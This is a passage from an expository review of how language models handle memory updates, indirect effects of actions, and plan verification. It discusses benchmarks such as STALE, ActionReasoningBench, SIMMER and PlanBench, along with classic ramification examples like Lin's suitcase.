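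Some of the expected answers are also debatable. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland later finds that dry heat has driven a bark scorpion indoors and into their boot. Chao and colleagues take this to show that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite marked the responses and agreed with human markers 95.8% of the time, so marking errors probably explain little of the gap between models.

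LightMem's search returned the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions, but it still failed 56% of those, so finding the evidence wasn't its main obstacle. When it stored a new conversation, its search for related memories returned the old fact in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of the old entries as needing an update. Both facts then stayed in memory, and for direct questions the old one ranked first 88% of the time. *PACMI* (2026), which proposes another memory system, points out that an outdated memory can remain highly relevant to a question, so a search by relevance will keep finding it.

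Plain models don't seem to reconcile the two facts in advance either. In two Qwen3.5 models, Chao and colleagues found clear attention from the question to both conversations, but only weak attention from the newer conversation to the older one. This fits what Tang and colleagues found for boxes and their contents. However, attention patterns don't establish what caused an answer, and each group in this analysis had at most 20 examples.

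Chao and colleagues' own system, CUPMEM, updates its old entries when new information arrives. A language model looks for entries that the information could affect, including those about other topics, and keeps, retires or replaces each one, or marks it as unknown. Later answers may treat only the active entries as current. This approach resembles progression, and it raised GPT-4o-mini's average from 8.7% to 68%.

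CUPMEM's lead over Gemini depends on the loaded requests. Without them, Gemini would average about 72% and CUPMEM 64%, although CUPMEM runs on a much weaker model. *PACMI* adds that a retired entry can still be useful as a record of the past. For example, someone with a broken leg may want to know which route they used to cycle.

A bigger gap in the scores is that every STALE scenario contains a real change, so the benchmark measures missed updates but not spurious ones. A system that declared every old memory outdated would do well on the direct questions and the loaded requests. CUPMEM may be discarding facts that still hold, and its 68% score doesn't show how many. Matched scenarios would reveal this, such as one where the user breaks a tooth playing basketball and can still cycle to work.

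## Indirect effects and state constraints

An action changes one fact directly, and a state constraint forces others to change. For example, moving block A onto block C changes A's position directly, and C stops being clear because a block is clear only when nothing is on it. Such indirect effects can go unstated, as when someone breaks a leg and can no longer cycle to work.

An obvious method for deriving indirect effects gives wrong results even in very small examples. It applies the direct effects, then changes as few other facts as possible until every constraint holds again.

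### Lin's suitcase

Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, argues that ordinary state constraints are too weak for this purpose. His well-known example is a suitcase with two latches that springs open when both are up. The first latch is already up, the second is down, and the suitcase is closed. Somebody then lifts the second latch. The state constraint is

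up(1) ∧ up(2) → open

Inertia would keep the first latch up and the suitcase closed, but the constraint doesn't allow both. Three states satisfy it with the second latch up:

| Outcome | First latch | Suitcase | Changes besides the second latch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suitcase opens | up | open | 1 |
| The first latch drops | down | closed | 1 |
| Both happen | down | open | 2 |

A reasoner who changes as little as possible rejects the last outcome because it includes all the changes of the other two. But the reasoner has no grounds for preferring the first outcome to the second, and so can conclude only that either the suitcase opened or the first latch dropped by itself. The same kind of tie occurs in the Yale shooting problem, where the gun may become unloaded by itself during the wait.

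McCain (1997), in *Causality in Commonsense Reasoning about Actions*, explains that a state constraint rules out some states as impossible but carries no information about causes. His example is a light with a single switch and the constraint that the light is on whenever the switch is closed. People can turn on the light by closing the switch, but they can't open the switch by turning off the light. The constraint doesn't capture this difference, because "if the switch is closed, the light is on" is logically equivalent to "if the light is off, the switch is open". A method that counts everything that follows from the direct effects and the constraints as an indirect effect will therefore also conclude that turning off the light opens the switch.

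Lin's remedy is a new predicate, Caused(p, v, s), which means that something causes proposition p to have the truth value v in situation s. The rule for the suitcase becomes

up(1, s) ∧ up(2, s) → Caused(open, true, s)

A fact now changes only if something causes it to. The rule provides a cause for the suitcase to open, but no rule provides one for a latch to drop, so the suitcase opens and the first latch stays up.

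McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, turn the same idea into a test for possible next states. As in the shooting story, every fact in the new state needs a source, which can now also be a causal rule applied to facts that already have a source. For the suitcase, the test works out like this:

```
suitcase opens:      second latch up     direct effect
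                     first latch up      true before and still true
                     suitcase open       causal rule

first latch drops:   second latch up     direct effect
                     suitcase closed     true before and still true
                     first latch down    no source
```

This meets both requirements that *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) sets for a solution. It weakens inertia enough to allow indirect effects, and it blocks unintuitive changes such as the latch dropping.

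These rules don't identify the cause. McCain argues that prediction and planning don't need this information, because they depend only on which histories are possible, but explanation does need it. If one switch controls lights A and B, then whenever A is on, something causes B to be on. A program with only that rule might wrongly output that B is on because A is on.

A constraint can also block an action instead of adding to its effects. For example, a second car can't enter an occupied parking space that holds only one, whereas choosing a second station on a radio stops the first. Both constraints have the form "at most one", so telling which one blocks the action requires knowledge of cars and radios. McCain and Turner express both kinds of constraint as causal laws.

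A language model given the suitcase example in ordinary English probably wouldn't predict that the latch drops, because a phrase like "springs open when" makes the direction of cause and effect clear. Published experiments mostly test the more basic ability to identify indirect effects at all and follow them to the end.

### From "on" to "clear" to "stable"

For ActionReasoningBench, Handa and colleagues added properties that depend on other properties, up to four levels deep. In Blocksworld the chain looks like this:

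| Level | Property | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | on a block, on the table, held | An action makes it true |
| 1 | clear | Nothing is on the block and the hand isn't holding it |
| 1 | hand empty | The hand isn't holding a block |
| 2 | stable | The block is clear and on the table |
| 3 | can be painted | The block is stable and the hand is empty |
| 4 | on display | The block can be painted and nothing is on it |

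In the three-block example, moving A from B to C directly changes two facts: A is no longer on B, and it is now on C. The move indirectly changes eight more: B becomes clear, stable, paintable and on display, and C stops being all four. While the hand is holding A, no block can be painted, including blocks the hand never touches.

Other ramifications in the benchmark involve only one property. A truck can be in only one place, so driving it to a new depot also means it has left the old one.

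### Results on ActionReasoningBench

The ramification questions come with a description that lists fewer effects than the PDDL version. For unstacking, the only effect listed is that the hand ends up holding the top block, so the model has to derive from the rules that the block underneath is now clear.

The table gives the number of correct answers, worked out from the percentages and standard errors that Handa and colleagues published.

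| Actions | GPT-4o, free answer | o1-preview, free answer | GPT-4o, true/false | o1-preview, true/false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 3 of 12 | 17 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| 10 | none | 3 of 13 | 12 of 21 | 11 of 14 |
| 19 | none | 1 of 13 | 12 of 21 | 10 of 14 |
| All | 0% | 7 of 38 (18.4%) | 41 of 63 (65%) | 39 of 49 (80%) |

The number of free-answer questions for GPT-4o is uncertain because its score of zero has no standard error, but the number was presumably about the same. o1-preview has fewer true/false results because it did not respond to some of the longer prompts.

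A model that gets 7 of 38 answers right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 9% to 33%. The sample is large enough to show that both models did badly on free answers and that o1-preview was probably better than GPT-4o. It is too small to determine whether longer sequences are harder, since the fall from three correct answers to one could easily be chance. GPT-4o's 57% accuracy on true/false questions after 10 and 19 actions is hard to distinguish from guessing.

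GPT-4o scored zero on the ramification questions, compared with 67% to 88% on the ordinary free-answer questions about fluents, states and effects. Part of this gap may come from the marking, since people marked the ramification answers, while a language model marked the ordinary ones, perhaps more leniently. The added properties also make a complete answer much longer.

In one published example, the hand takes b3 off b5 and puts it on the table, and GPT-4o has to list every true and false property of a state with seven blocks. A count of the properties that the paper defines for this domain gives 14 true facts and 71 false ones for a complete answer. GPT-4o included only three negated facts, so its answer would have been wrong even if it had derived every indirect effect correctly.

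GPT-4o also made mistakes in the derivation. In the same answer, it listed b4 as clear even though it listed b1 as being on b4. It made the same mistake about b6, which had b2 on top of it. These two errors at the first level of the chain led to six more at the levels above, because GPT-4o inferred that b4 and b6 were both stable, could be painted and were on display. Those inferences would have been correct if the two blocks had been clear.

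Handa and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o answered from memory, but this example fits that explanation poorly. GPT-4o included the added properties here and applied their rules correctly, but it made its mistake on "clear", which has always been part of Blocksworld. Memory could still explain the answers that left out the added properties. One could test this by putting the same rules into a newly invented domain, where the omissions should become rarer if memory is the cause.

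o1-preview identified most of the added properties, according to Handa and colleagues, but had trouble with negated facts. In its published example, someone removes b9 from b8. The description specifies that the hand is then holding b9, but o1-preview assumed that b9 was on the table and the hand was empty. Of the 19 facts in its answer, 13 are wrong, and eight of those come from this one assumption. A model can therefore get indirect effects wrong because it has misread a direct one, and a low score on ramification questions doesn't show which happened.

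The main test had more questions but gives weaker evidence about ramification, because its descriptions list changes to "clear" among an action's effects, so the models didn't have to derive them. On true/false questions about derived fluents (those that depend on other fluents), GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 83% after one action to 75% after ten and 74% after nineteen. On base fluents, which don't depend on others, it rose from 81% after one action to 89% after ten and 90% after nineteen. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 80% to 67% on derived fluents and stayed at about 75% on base ones.

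### Contamination in a simulated kitchen

Tests of newer models show similar omissions, though few isolate indirect effects. In EnvSimBench, for example, models left out log entries that the tool's code explicitly listed. STALE comes closer to isolating them, since half of its scenarios link the new statement to a different fact.

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies indirect effects in plans for a kitchen robot. In its main example, the robot slices raw chicken on a board, cooks the chicken, and then slices vegetables for a salad on the same unwashed board. Every action is executable, but the salad isn't safe to eat.

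Contamination is harder to track than whether a block is clear, which can be determined from the blocks' current positions. Raw chicken may be in the oven by the time the vegetables reach the cutting board, so the objects' current positions don't show that the board is contaminated. The model has to derive this indirect effect when the chicken touches the board and then, by inertia, assume that the board stays contaminated until somebody washes it.

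The SIMMER kitchen has 77 actions and 262 objects, taken from recipes on wikiHow and Instructables. GPT-5.4 extracted them and drafted their formal definitions, and the researchers corrected its work. There are 100 cooking tasks, with an average of about 27 actions and 32 objects each. For each task, a model writes a complete plan without any feedback. A program then checks the plan in two stages:

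1. It goes through the actions in order, updates the state and records every violated precondition as an immediate failure. It also tracks contamination from raw meat and unwashed vegetables to surfaces, and from there to other food.
2. After the last action, it inspects the final state for latent failures, which are problems that didn't stop any action. Examples are contaminated food that nobody cooked afterwards and a stove that is still on.

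The table shows how many of each model's 100 plans had each kind of failure, along with the average number of failures per plan.

| Model | No failure | Immediate failure | Latent failure | Immediate per plan | Latent per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 74 | 56 | 1.75 | 1.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 | 66 | 32 | 1.97 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 85 | 29 | 2.64 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 99 | 52 | 5.44 | 1.09 |
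| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 96 | 48 | 4.88 | 1.66 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1 | 99 | 46 | 4.42 | 1.73 |

These models date from early 2026 or earlier, and most ran with little or no extended reasoning. GPT-5.4 was set to low effort, and Llama and Qwen had thinking switched off.

Few plans are free of failures, mostly because they include actions the robot can't carry out. These immediate failures make up between 61% and 83% of each model's total. The most common kind ignores the robot's physical limits, such as grabbing an egg while it is already holding a bowl. Others include opening a fridge that is already open or chopping a liquid. A small share are closer to format errors, because the plan names an object or action that doesn't exist. Even if latent failures didn't count, the best model would have only 34 plans without a failure, and the worst would have one.

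Latent failures are nevertheless common in plans that the robot could carry out. Of GPT-5.4's 26 plans without an immediate failure, 13 had a latent one, compared with 17 of 34 for Gemini and 4 of 15 for Claude. The other three models together produced only six plans without an immediate failure.

In the remaining plans, one kind of failure can cause the other. The checking program skips any action whose name or object doesn't exist, so if a model used the wrong name for the stove when switching it off, the stove would stay on and the plan would also have a latent failure.

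Lu and colleagues sorted the latent failures into three types. In the most common type, the model fails to track how a state such as contamination spreads by contact. In the second, the plan skips a step that common sense requires, such as washing a dirty eggshell before cracking it. In the third, the plan omits a step after the dish is finished, such as turning off the oven. Only the first type involves indirect effects. Two people sorted the failures independently and agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa of 0.72), but they had trouble telling the first type from the second.

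Lu and colleagues classify most latent failures as irreversible, meaning that no later action can undo them. Irreversible failures make up 84% to 97% of latent failures for four of the models, but only about half for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The term is somewhat strong for contamination, since their program accepts contaminated food if the robot cooks it afterwards.

### What the models knew about the rules

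Each prompt contained the preconditions and effects of the available actions, the properties, states and locations of the objects, and an instruction to track the state carefully. But the basic prompt didn't mention food safety, and none of the ten action definitions printed in the paper lists contamination as an effect. For example, the definition of putting an object on a surface lists only two effects: the object is on the surface, and the robot's hands are empty.

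In PDDL, only the effects listed in the description happen. If the other 67 definitions are similar, a model that followed the description literally had no reason to wash the board. SIMMER therefore tests whether a model adds everyday knowledge to the description it receives, whereas ActionReasoningBench tests whether it applies stated rules. A household robot needs both abilities, but a failure on SIMMER doesn't show that the model would mishandle a contamination rule if given one.

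### Asking the model to look ahead

Lu and colleagues tried to reduce the failures with a longer prompt, which they call counterfactual foresight simulation. Before committing to each action, the model has to go through several checks:

1. What is the robot holding, where are the objects, and which containers and appliances are open or on?
2. Do the action's preconditions hold?
3. What will the action change, and will it cause anything unintended or get in the way of the next step?
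4. Does it create a food safety hazard?
5. At the end of the plan, is every object in a safe state?

If any check fails, the model revises the action. In one task, GPT-5.4 originally touched raw bacon and then bread without washing its hands, and left the stove on. With the new prompt, it handled the bread and parmesan before the bacon and turned off the stove before serving.

The table compares latent failures per plan under this method and under Self-Refine, an existing method in which the model writes a complete draft and then corrects it using a checklist.

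| Model | Basic prompt | Self-Refine | Foresight | Change with foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.11 | 0.40 | 0.34 | −69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.37 | −26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.06 | 0.26 | 0.30 | −72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.92 | −16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.66 | 1.60 | 1.23 | −26% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1.73 | 1.35 | 1.32 | −24% |

Foresight also raised the number of plans without any failure from 13 to 54 for GPT-5.4 and from 11 to 52 for Claude. But it had no clear advantage over Self-Refine in reducing latent failures for either model. GPT-5.4 had latent failures in 17 plans with foresight and 14 with Self-Refine, while Claude had them in 20 plans with foresight and 16 with Self-Refine.

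The two largest reductions probably overstate the effect of the prompt. In the foresight runs, GPT-5.4 used high reasoning effort instead of low, and Claude had extended thinking switched on. The other four models kept their original settings, and their latent failures fell by only 16% to 26%. All of them except Gemini are also weaker on this test, so the extra reasoning may not explain the whole difference. The paper's significance test also gives a smaller improvement for GPT-5.4 than its main results do, 0.58 fewer latent failures per plan instead of 0.77. The smaller figure would be a reduction of 52%.

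An experiment with parts of the prompt shows which instructions mattered for GPT-5.4:

| Prompt | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.75 | 1.11 |
| With state tracking only | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| With safety checks only | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| Full foresight | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Tracking the state greatly reduced immediate failures but did not reduce latent ones. This would make sense if the model tracked only what the description mentioned, and so left contamination out of the state it wrote down. The safety checks, which name the hazards in question, halved latent failures. The foresight prompt mentions using one cutting board for raw protein and vegetables, touching ready-to-eat food after unwashed fruit, and serving uncooked eggs.

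GPT-5.4 evidently had enough information about contamination to avoid it when reminded, but it often failed to use that information when planning a meal without a reminder. A prompt that lists the hazards leaves the model less to identify on its own, so the improvement may not carry over to hazards that the prompt's author didn't think of. A fairer test of foresight would use a general instruction to look for side effects and count failures involving hazards that the prompt doesn't name.

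Letting the model act one step at a time didn't solve the problem either. Lu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 with two interactive methods, ReAct and Inner Monologue, which gave it an update from the simulated kitchen after every action. Immediate failures fell from 1.75 per plan to 0.06 with ReAct and 0.28 with Inner Monologue, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98 and 1.91, respectively. A dirty board doesn't stop the robot from slicing lettuce, so the feedback didn't prompt the model to go back and wash it.

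## Checking stated preconditions and verifying plans

In most of SIMMER's kitchen plans, the robot couldn't carry out at least one action. The program that found these failures was doing plan verification, which means deciding whether a given sequence of actions can be carried out and reaches its goal. The procedure is short:

```
state = initial state
for each action in the plan:
    if a precondition of the action is false in state:
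        stop: the plan is invalid at this action
    state = (state − deleted facts) + added facts
if every goal fact is true in state:  the plan is valid
otherwise:                            the plan misses its goal
```

### A four-step plan with a hidden violation

Suppose again that A is on B, while B and C are on the table. The goal is to have B on C. In the version of Blocksworld with four actions, someone proposes this plan:

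| Step | Action | Preconditions | Result of the check | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack A from B | A is on B, A is clear, hand is empty | All hold | Hand holds A; B and C are clear and on the table |
| 2 | Stack A on C | Hand holds A, C is clear | Both hold | A is on C; A and B are clear; B and C are on the table; hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table, B is clear, hand is empty | All hold | Hand holds B; A is on C; A is clear; C is on the table |
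| 4 | Stack B on C | Hand holds B, C is clear | C is not clear | Stop |

The violation is easy to miss because C was clear at the start and the action that covered it came two steps earlier. Putting A on the table in step 2 would fix the plan.

Checking only the final result could also miss the violation. If a program applied the effects of step 4 anyway, B would be on C and the plan would appear to reach its goal. *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (2026), which trains models to plan for robots, describes a similar case in which the robot places a candle in a closed basket. Its checker records the violation and continues, to give the model as much feedback as possible. A checker used only to decide whether a plan is valid can stop at the first violation, and anything found later may only be a consequence of it.

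### Why checking is easier than finding

The verifier needed ten precondition checks for this plan. In general, the number of checks grows in proportion to the plan's length. *SAGE* (2026), a planning system tested in a simulated environment, checks preconditions with about 250 lines of hand-written rules and no language model.

Finding a plan also requires choosing the actions. If ten actions are possible in every state, there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 actions. Planners can skip nearly all of them in many domains, but no known method works efficiently in every domain. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) point out in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* that classical planning is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

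Some domains are much easier than this worst case. In Blocksworld, a planner can always put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. Checking can also be slow if the plan is very long. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs needs over a million moves, although each move is easy to check.

### How a model reaches the wrong verdict

A language model that verifies the four-step plan could make several different mistakes:

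- **Overlooked violation.** The model knows that A is on C but doesn't check whether C is clear before step 4.
- **Wrong state.** The model checks whether C is clear, but it missed the update in step 2 and still has C recorded as clear.
- **Invented precondition.** The model rejects step 3 because it believes that A must be on the table before the hand can pick up B.

The invented precondition leads to the verdict "invalid", which happens to be correct, so the model would get credit on a yes/no question. Asking the model for the first impossible action and the precondition it violates would expose the mistake.

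Plans can also be wrong because they miss their goal, and a model may notice this more easily than a violated precondition. On TRAC's plan verification questions, Wu and Liu report scores of 89% for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with plain prompting, and 96% for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o-mini scored only 73% on executability, so its 89% on plan verification doesn't show that it checked preconditions well.

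### Counting instead of simulating

Sarrof, Du and colleagues studied whether transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, can learn to verify long plans after training only on short ones (*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, 2026). They found that the answer depends on what the actions in a domain can do.

They call a domain well-formed if every listed effect of an action changes something whenever the action happens. Four-action Blocksworld qualifies. Stacking a block on C, for example, requires C to be clear and always makes it not clear. In such a domain, a model can determine whether a fact is true by counting, without working out the states in between. C starts out clear, so the count starts at 1. Before step 4, no action makes C clear and one action makes it not clear, so the total is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and C is not clear.

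Counting additions and removals gives wrong answers if an action can have no effect. In the researchers' Colors domain, the agent adds coloured balls to bags, and adding red to a bag that already contains red does nothing. Suppose the bag starts without red, and the agent adds red twice and then removes it. The count is 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, but the bag contains no red. The model has to find the last action involving red instead. For lights that toggle, the final state depends on whether the number of flips is odd or even.

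Under an idealised account of training, Sarrof and colleagues prove that transformers can learn to verify longer plans in well-formed domains. The same is true of domains where actions never make a fact false. They also prove that this fails for some domains outside these classes. To test the theory, they trained networks with the GPT-2 architecture on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200:

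| Domain | What the actions do | Accuracy on longer plans |
|---|---|---|
| Colors, well-formed | The agent can't add a colour that is already there | High |
| Colors, unrestricted | Adding a colour again does nothing | Falls with length |
| Lights Out, toggling | A press flips a light and its neighbours | Chance level |
| Lights Out, well-formed | A separate action for each combination of lights | Perfect |

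The two versions of Lights Out describe the same game, so the difference comes from how each divides it into actions. The well-formed version needs eight actions just for pressing the light in one corner.

The standard problem generators produce only well-formed problems for 70% of the domains in the learning track of the 2023 planning competition. Benchmarks built from these domains may therefore make plan verification look easier than it would be in an everyday setting, such as an office with many light switches.

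The networks had to give a verdict immediately, without writing out any states. A model that reasons step by step can follow the ordinary procedure, so these limits don't necessarily apply to it. Large models also did well on StateBench problems where the last assignment determines the answer, which suggests that they perform better than the theory might imply.

### o1 and the renamed blocks

Most evidence about reasoning-trained models concerns finding plans. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on PlanBench within about a week of the model's release, in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* added the Logistics domain. The table shows how often the models found a valid plan.

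| Problems | Number | Best earlier model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 600 | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| The same, with unrelated names | 600 | 4.3% | 52.8% |
| The same, with random strings as names | 600 | 0% | 37.3% |
| Blocksworld, 6 to 20 blocks | 110 | not given | 23.6% |
| Logistics | 200 | not given | 94% |
| Logistics, with random strings as names | 200 | not given | 52% |

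Renaming the actions, facts and objects leaves every precondition and effect in place. A program that worked only from the description would do equally well on both versions, as the classical planner Fast Downward did. o1-preview's performance evidently depended heavily on words such as "stack" and "clear".

The original problems need plans of 2 to 16 steps, and the shortest plans for the larger ones have 20 to 40. o1-preview solved 26 of the 110 larger problems, mostly those with solutions shorter than 28 steps. The number of reasoning tokens it used levelled off on harder problems, so an OpenAI limit on those tokens may have lowered its score.

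Running a hundred problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $0.65 with GPT-4o. o1-preview took about 40 seconds for an ordinary Blocksworld problem, while Fast Downward solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer.

### Frontier models against classical planners

These results soon became outdated. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested newer models on 360 freshly generated problems, 45 in each of eight competition domains. The Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, and some need over 1,000 steps. Each model received the PDDL files and could not use tools. VAL, a standard plan validator, checked every answer.

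| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Random names reduced DeepSeek-R1's total by 41%, GPT-5's by 26% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 6%. Memory of similar problems does not seem to explain Gemini's smaller loss. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains despite the random names, but it solved seven fewer problems in those four and seven fewer in the four it never recognised. If memory had been important, the loss would probably have been smaller in the domains it recognised.

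Results varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in Spanner to Scorpion Maidu's 30, but only 16 in Rovers to Scorpion Maidu's 31. Its overall lead of 11 problems is too small to establish that it is the better planner. Each classical planner had one processor core, 8 GiB of memory and up to 30 minutes per problem, but often finished in seconds. Gemini sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on a single problem.

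Several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one with 1,729. If a model never repaired its mistakes, it would need about 99.7% accuracy per step to complete a 200-step plan half the time. Long valid plans are therefore good evidence that reasoning-trained models can respect stated preconditions.

These studies are weaker evidence about verification. A model that writes its own plan can follow a routine that avoids errors. For example, Gemini often solved Blocksworld problems by first putting all the blocks on the table. A verifier has to follow whatever plan it receives, including one that covers block C and then includes an action that requires C to be clear. None of these studies measures how often GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro would notice a single violation in someone else's 200-step plan.

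Results on ACPBench Hard seem much bleaker. Kokel and colleagues report that, with a few exceptions, every model they tested scored below 65% on its tasks, including reasoning-trained ones. They conclude that the models lack even the basic ability to identify which actions are possible. This is probably too strong, because the task requires a complete list of possible actions, while a plan needs only one useful action at a time. A model could regularly leave one action off the list and still plan well.

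### Agents that could look before acting

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tests the same models on two versions of planning. In the offline version, a model reads the whole problem in English and writes a complete plan. In the online version, an agent acts one step at a time, with tools for inspecting the current state, reading the rules for each action and acting. If it attempts an action whose preconditions don't hold, the episode ends immediately. The researchers chose this rule because an impossible action could be dangerous in a real system.

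There are 50 problems in five domains. Three domains are standard, and two are new: one involves assigning network traffic to servers, and the other involves assigning patients to hospital beds. A hidden PDDL model determines whether each action is possible. The table gives the percentage of the 40 solvable problems that each model solved. ReAct, the basic agent, alternates between reasoning and tool calls.

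| Model | Offline, plain prompt | Offline, best prompt | Online, ReAct | Online, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5 | 27.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 77.5 | 40 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25 | 25 | 12.5 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45 | 65 | 32.5 | 32.5 |

Every model did worse online than offline, even though acting online should never be harder. An agent can use four tool calls to collect all the information that the offline version provides, then write a complete plan and carry it out within the limit on tool calls.

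Violated preconditions ended about two thirds of the online episodes on solvable problems. Offline, they accounted for 89% of the failed plans. The online agents were warned that an impossible action would end the episode and advised to inspect the state when unsure. On average they took 5.8 actions and inspected the state 0.5 times. In 58% of the episodes with any actions, they never inspected it.

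Rare inspection can't fully explain the gap, since an offline planner can't inspect anything. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the agents were overconfident and committed to actions before they had a complete plan. Another possible reason is that the offline prompt includes the rules for every action, while an online agent has to ask for them and may have violated some it never looked up.

The critic was a second call to the same model, which reviewed each action before the agent could take it. It saw the same history as the agent and couldn't inspect the state. Violations ended 66% of episodes with the critic and 67% without it. The share of episodes that ran out of tool calls rose from 0.6% to 15%, because every rejected action used up a call. The critic also raised token use by 80%.

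In SIMMER, by contrast, automatic updates almost eliminated GPT-5.4's immediate failures. GPT-5.4 is a much stronger model, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But an agent that receives an update automatically doesn't have to realise that it needs one.

The four models date from 2024 and early 2025. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose models without reasoning training because the prompting methods they wanted to test were designed for such models. They ran each combination only once. With 40 solvable problems, a difference between two online methods had to be at least 22.5 percentage points to be statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from the critic. The main practical result, that all four models usually failed to inspect the state even when a mistake would end the task, is easier to trust.

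### Recognising that no plan exists

Proving that a planning problem is unsolvable requires an argument that covers every possible sequence of actions. A verifier can reject a thousand plans without proving this. Sometimes the argument is short: if the goal is to have A on B and B on A, no sequence can work because the state constraints rule out the goal.

Valmeekam and colleagues changed the goals of 100 Blocksworld problems to make them impossible. o1-preview recognised 27 of them as impossible, gave a full plan for 54 and returned an empty plan for the other 19. When random strings replaced the names, it recognised 16% of the impossible problems and declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

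The older models in the October 2026 study wrongly called a problem unsolvable in 1 of 1,440 episodes, but they recognised an unsolvable problem in only 32 of 360, or 9%. Of the 22 offline successes, 13 were on a single problem in which the robot's grippers could never pick up a ball. In other problems, the researchers had removed the only truck in a city or reduced a server's capacity below what the goal required, and the models usually planned as if the goal could still be reached.

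Corrêa and colleagues counted only the problems for which a model found a valid plan, so their results don't show whether newer models are better at recognising unsolvable problems.

### Can a model check its own plans?

Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University has long argued that language models can't reliably verify plans. The group argues that a model can propose plans, but a separate program should verify them. In a 2023 study, the group found that models used as verifiers approved many invalid plans. A later study by Stechly and others in the group compared a model's own criticism with a perfect verifier's.

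Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a more favourable conclusion in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). In their method, a model writes a plan and then checks it. If it finds a mistake, it tries again with the rejected plan and the criticism in its prompt, for up to ten rounds. The table shows the percentage of problems with a valid final plan. The GPT-4 figures come from Stechly's study, as Bohnet and colleagues report them.

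| Model | Problems | No checking | Own checking | Perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 40 | 55 | 87 |
| GPT-4 | Renamed Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 50 | 86 | 92 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Renamed Blocksworld | 22 | 35 | 37 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Blocksworld, 3 to 7 blocks | 57 | 80 | 93 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Logistics | 61 | 93 | 95 |
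| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Harder Logistics | 19 | 33 | 39 |

When Gemini checked each plan five times and took a majority vote, its score on the smallest Blocksworld problems rose to 89%. Checking each plan once, GPT-4o improved from 43% to 64% on the same problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68% to 90%.

The wording of the checking prompt made a huge difference. The full prompt contained the domain description and told Gemini to look up the preconditions of each action, check them and write out the resulting state, much as a verification program would. Bohnet and colleagues removed these parts one after another and tested each version on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks:

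| Checking prompt | First plan | After self-critique |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| Without the domain description | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| Also without the three-step procedure | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Also without the instruction to check each action | 56.1% | 57.5% |

Self-critique had almost no benefit with the shortest prompt, which included an instruction to reason step by step but none to check every action. This result could explain part of the disagreement with earlier studies, though those also used different models and planning prompts.

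In most of its remaining checking errors, Gemini approved an invalid plan, and it very rarely rejected a valid one. Random slips would produce the opposite pattern. A model that evaluates each precondition correctly 99% of the time would wrongly reject a valid plan requiring 60 checks about 45% of the time, but it would usually catch a real violation. Gemini's errors look more like skipped checks or missed updates.

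How much harm wrong approvals do depends on how good the model is at planning in the first place. Let a be the chance that an attempted plan is valid, t the share of valid plans that the checker approves, and f the share of invalid plans that it approves. If the model keeps trying until the checker approves, and its attempts are independent, the chance that the approved plan is valid is

a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f)

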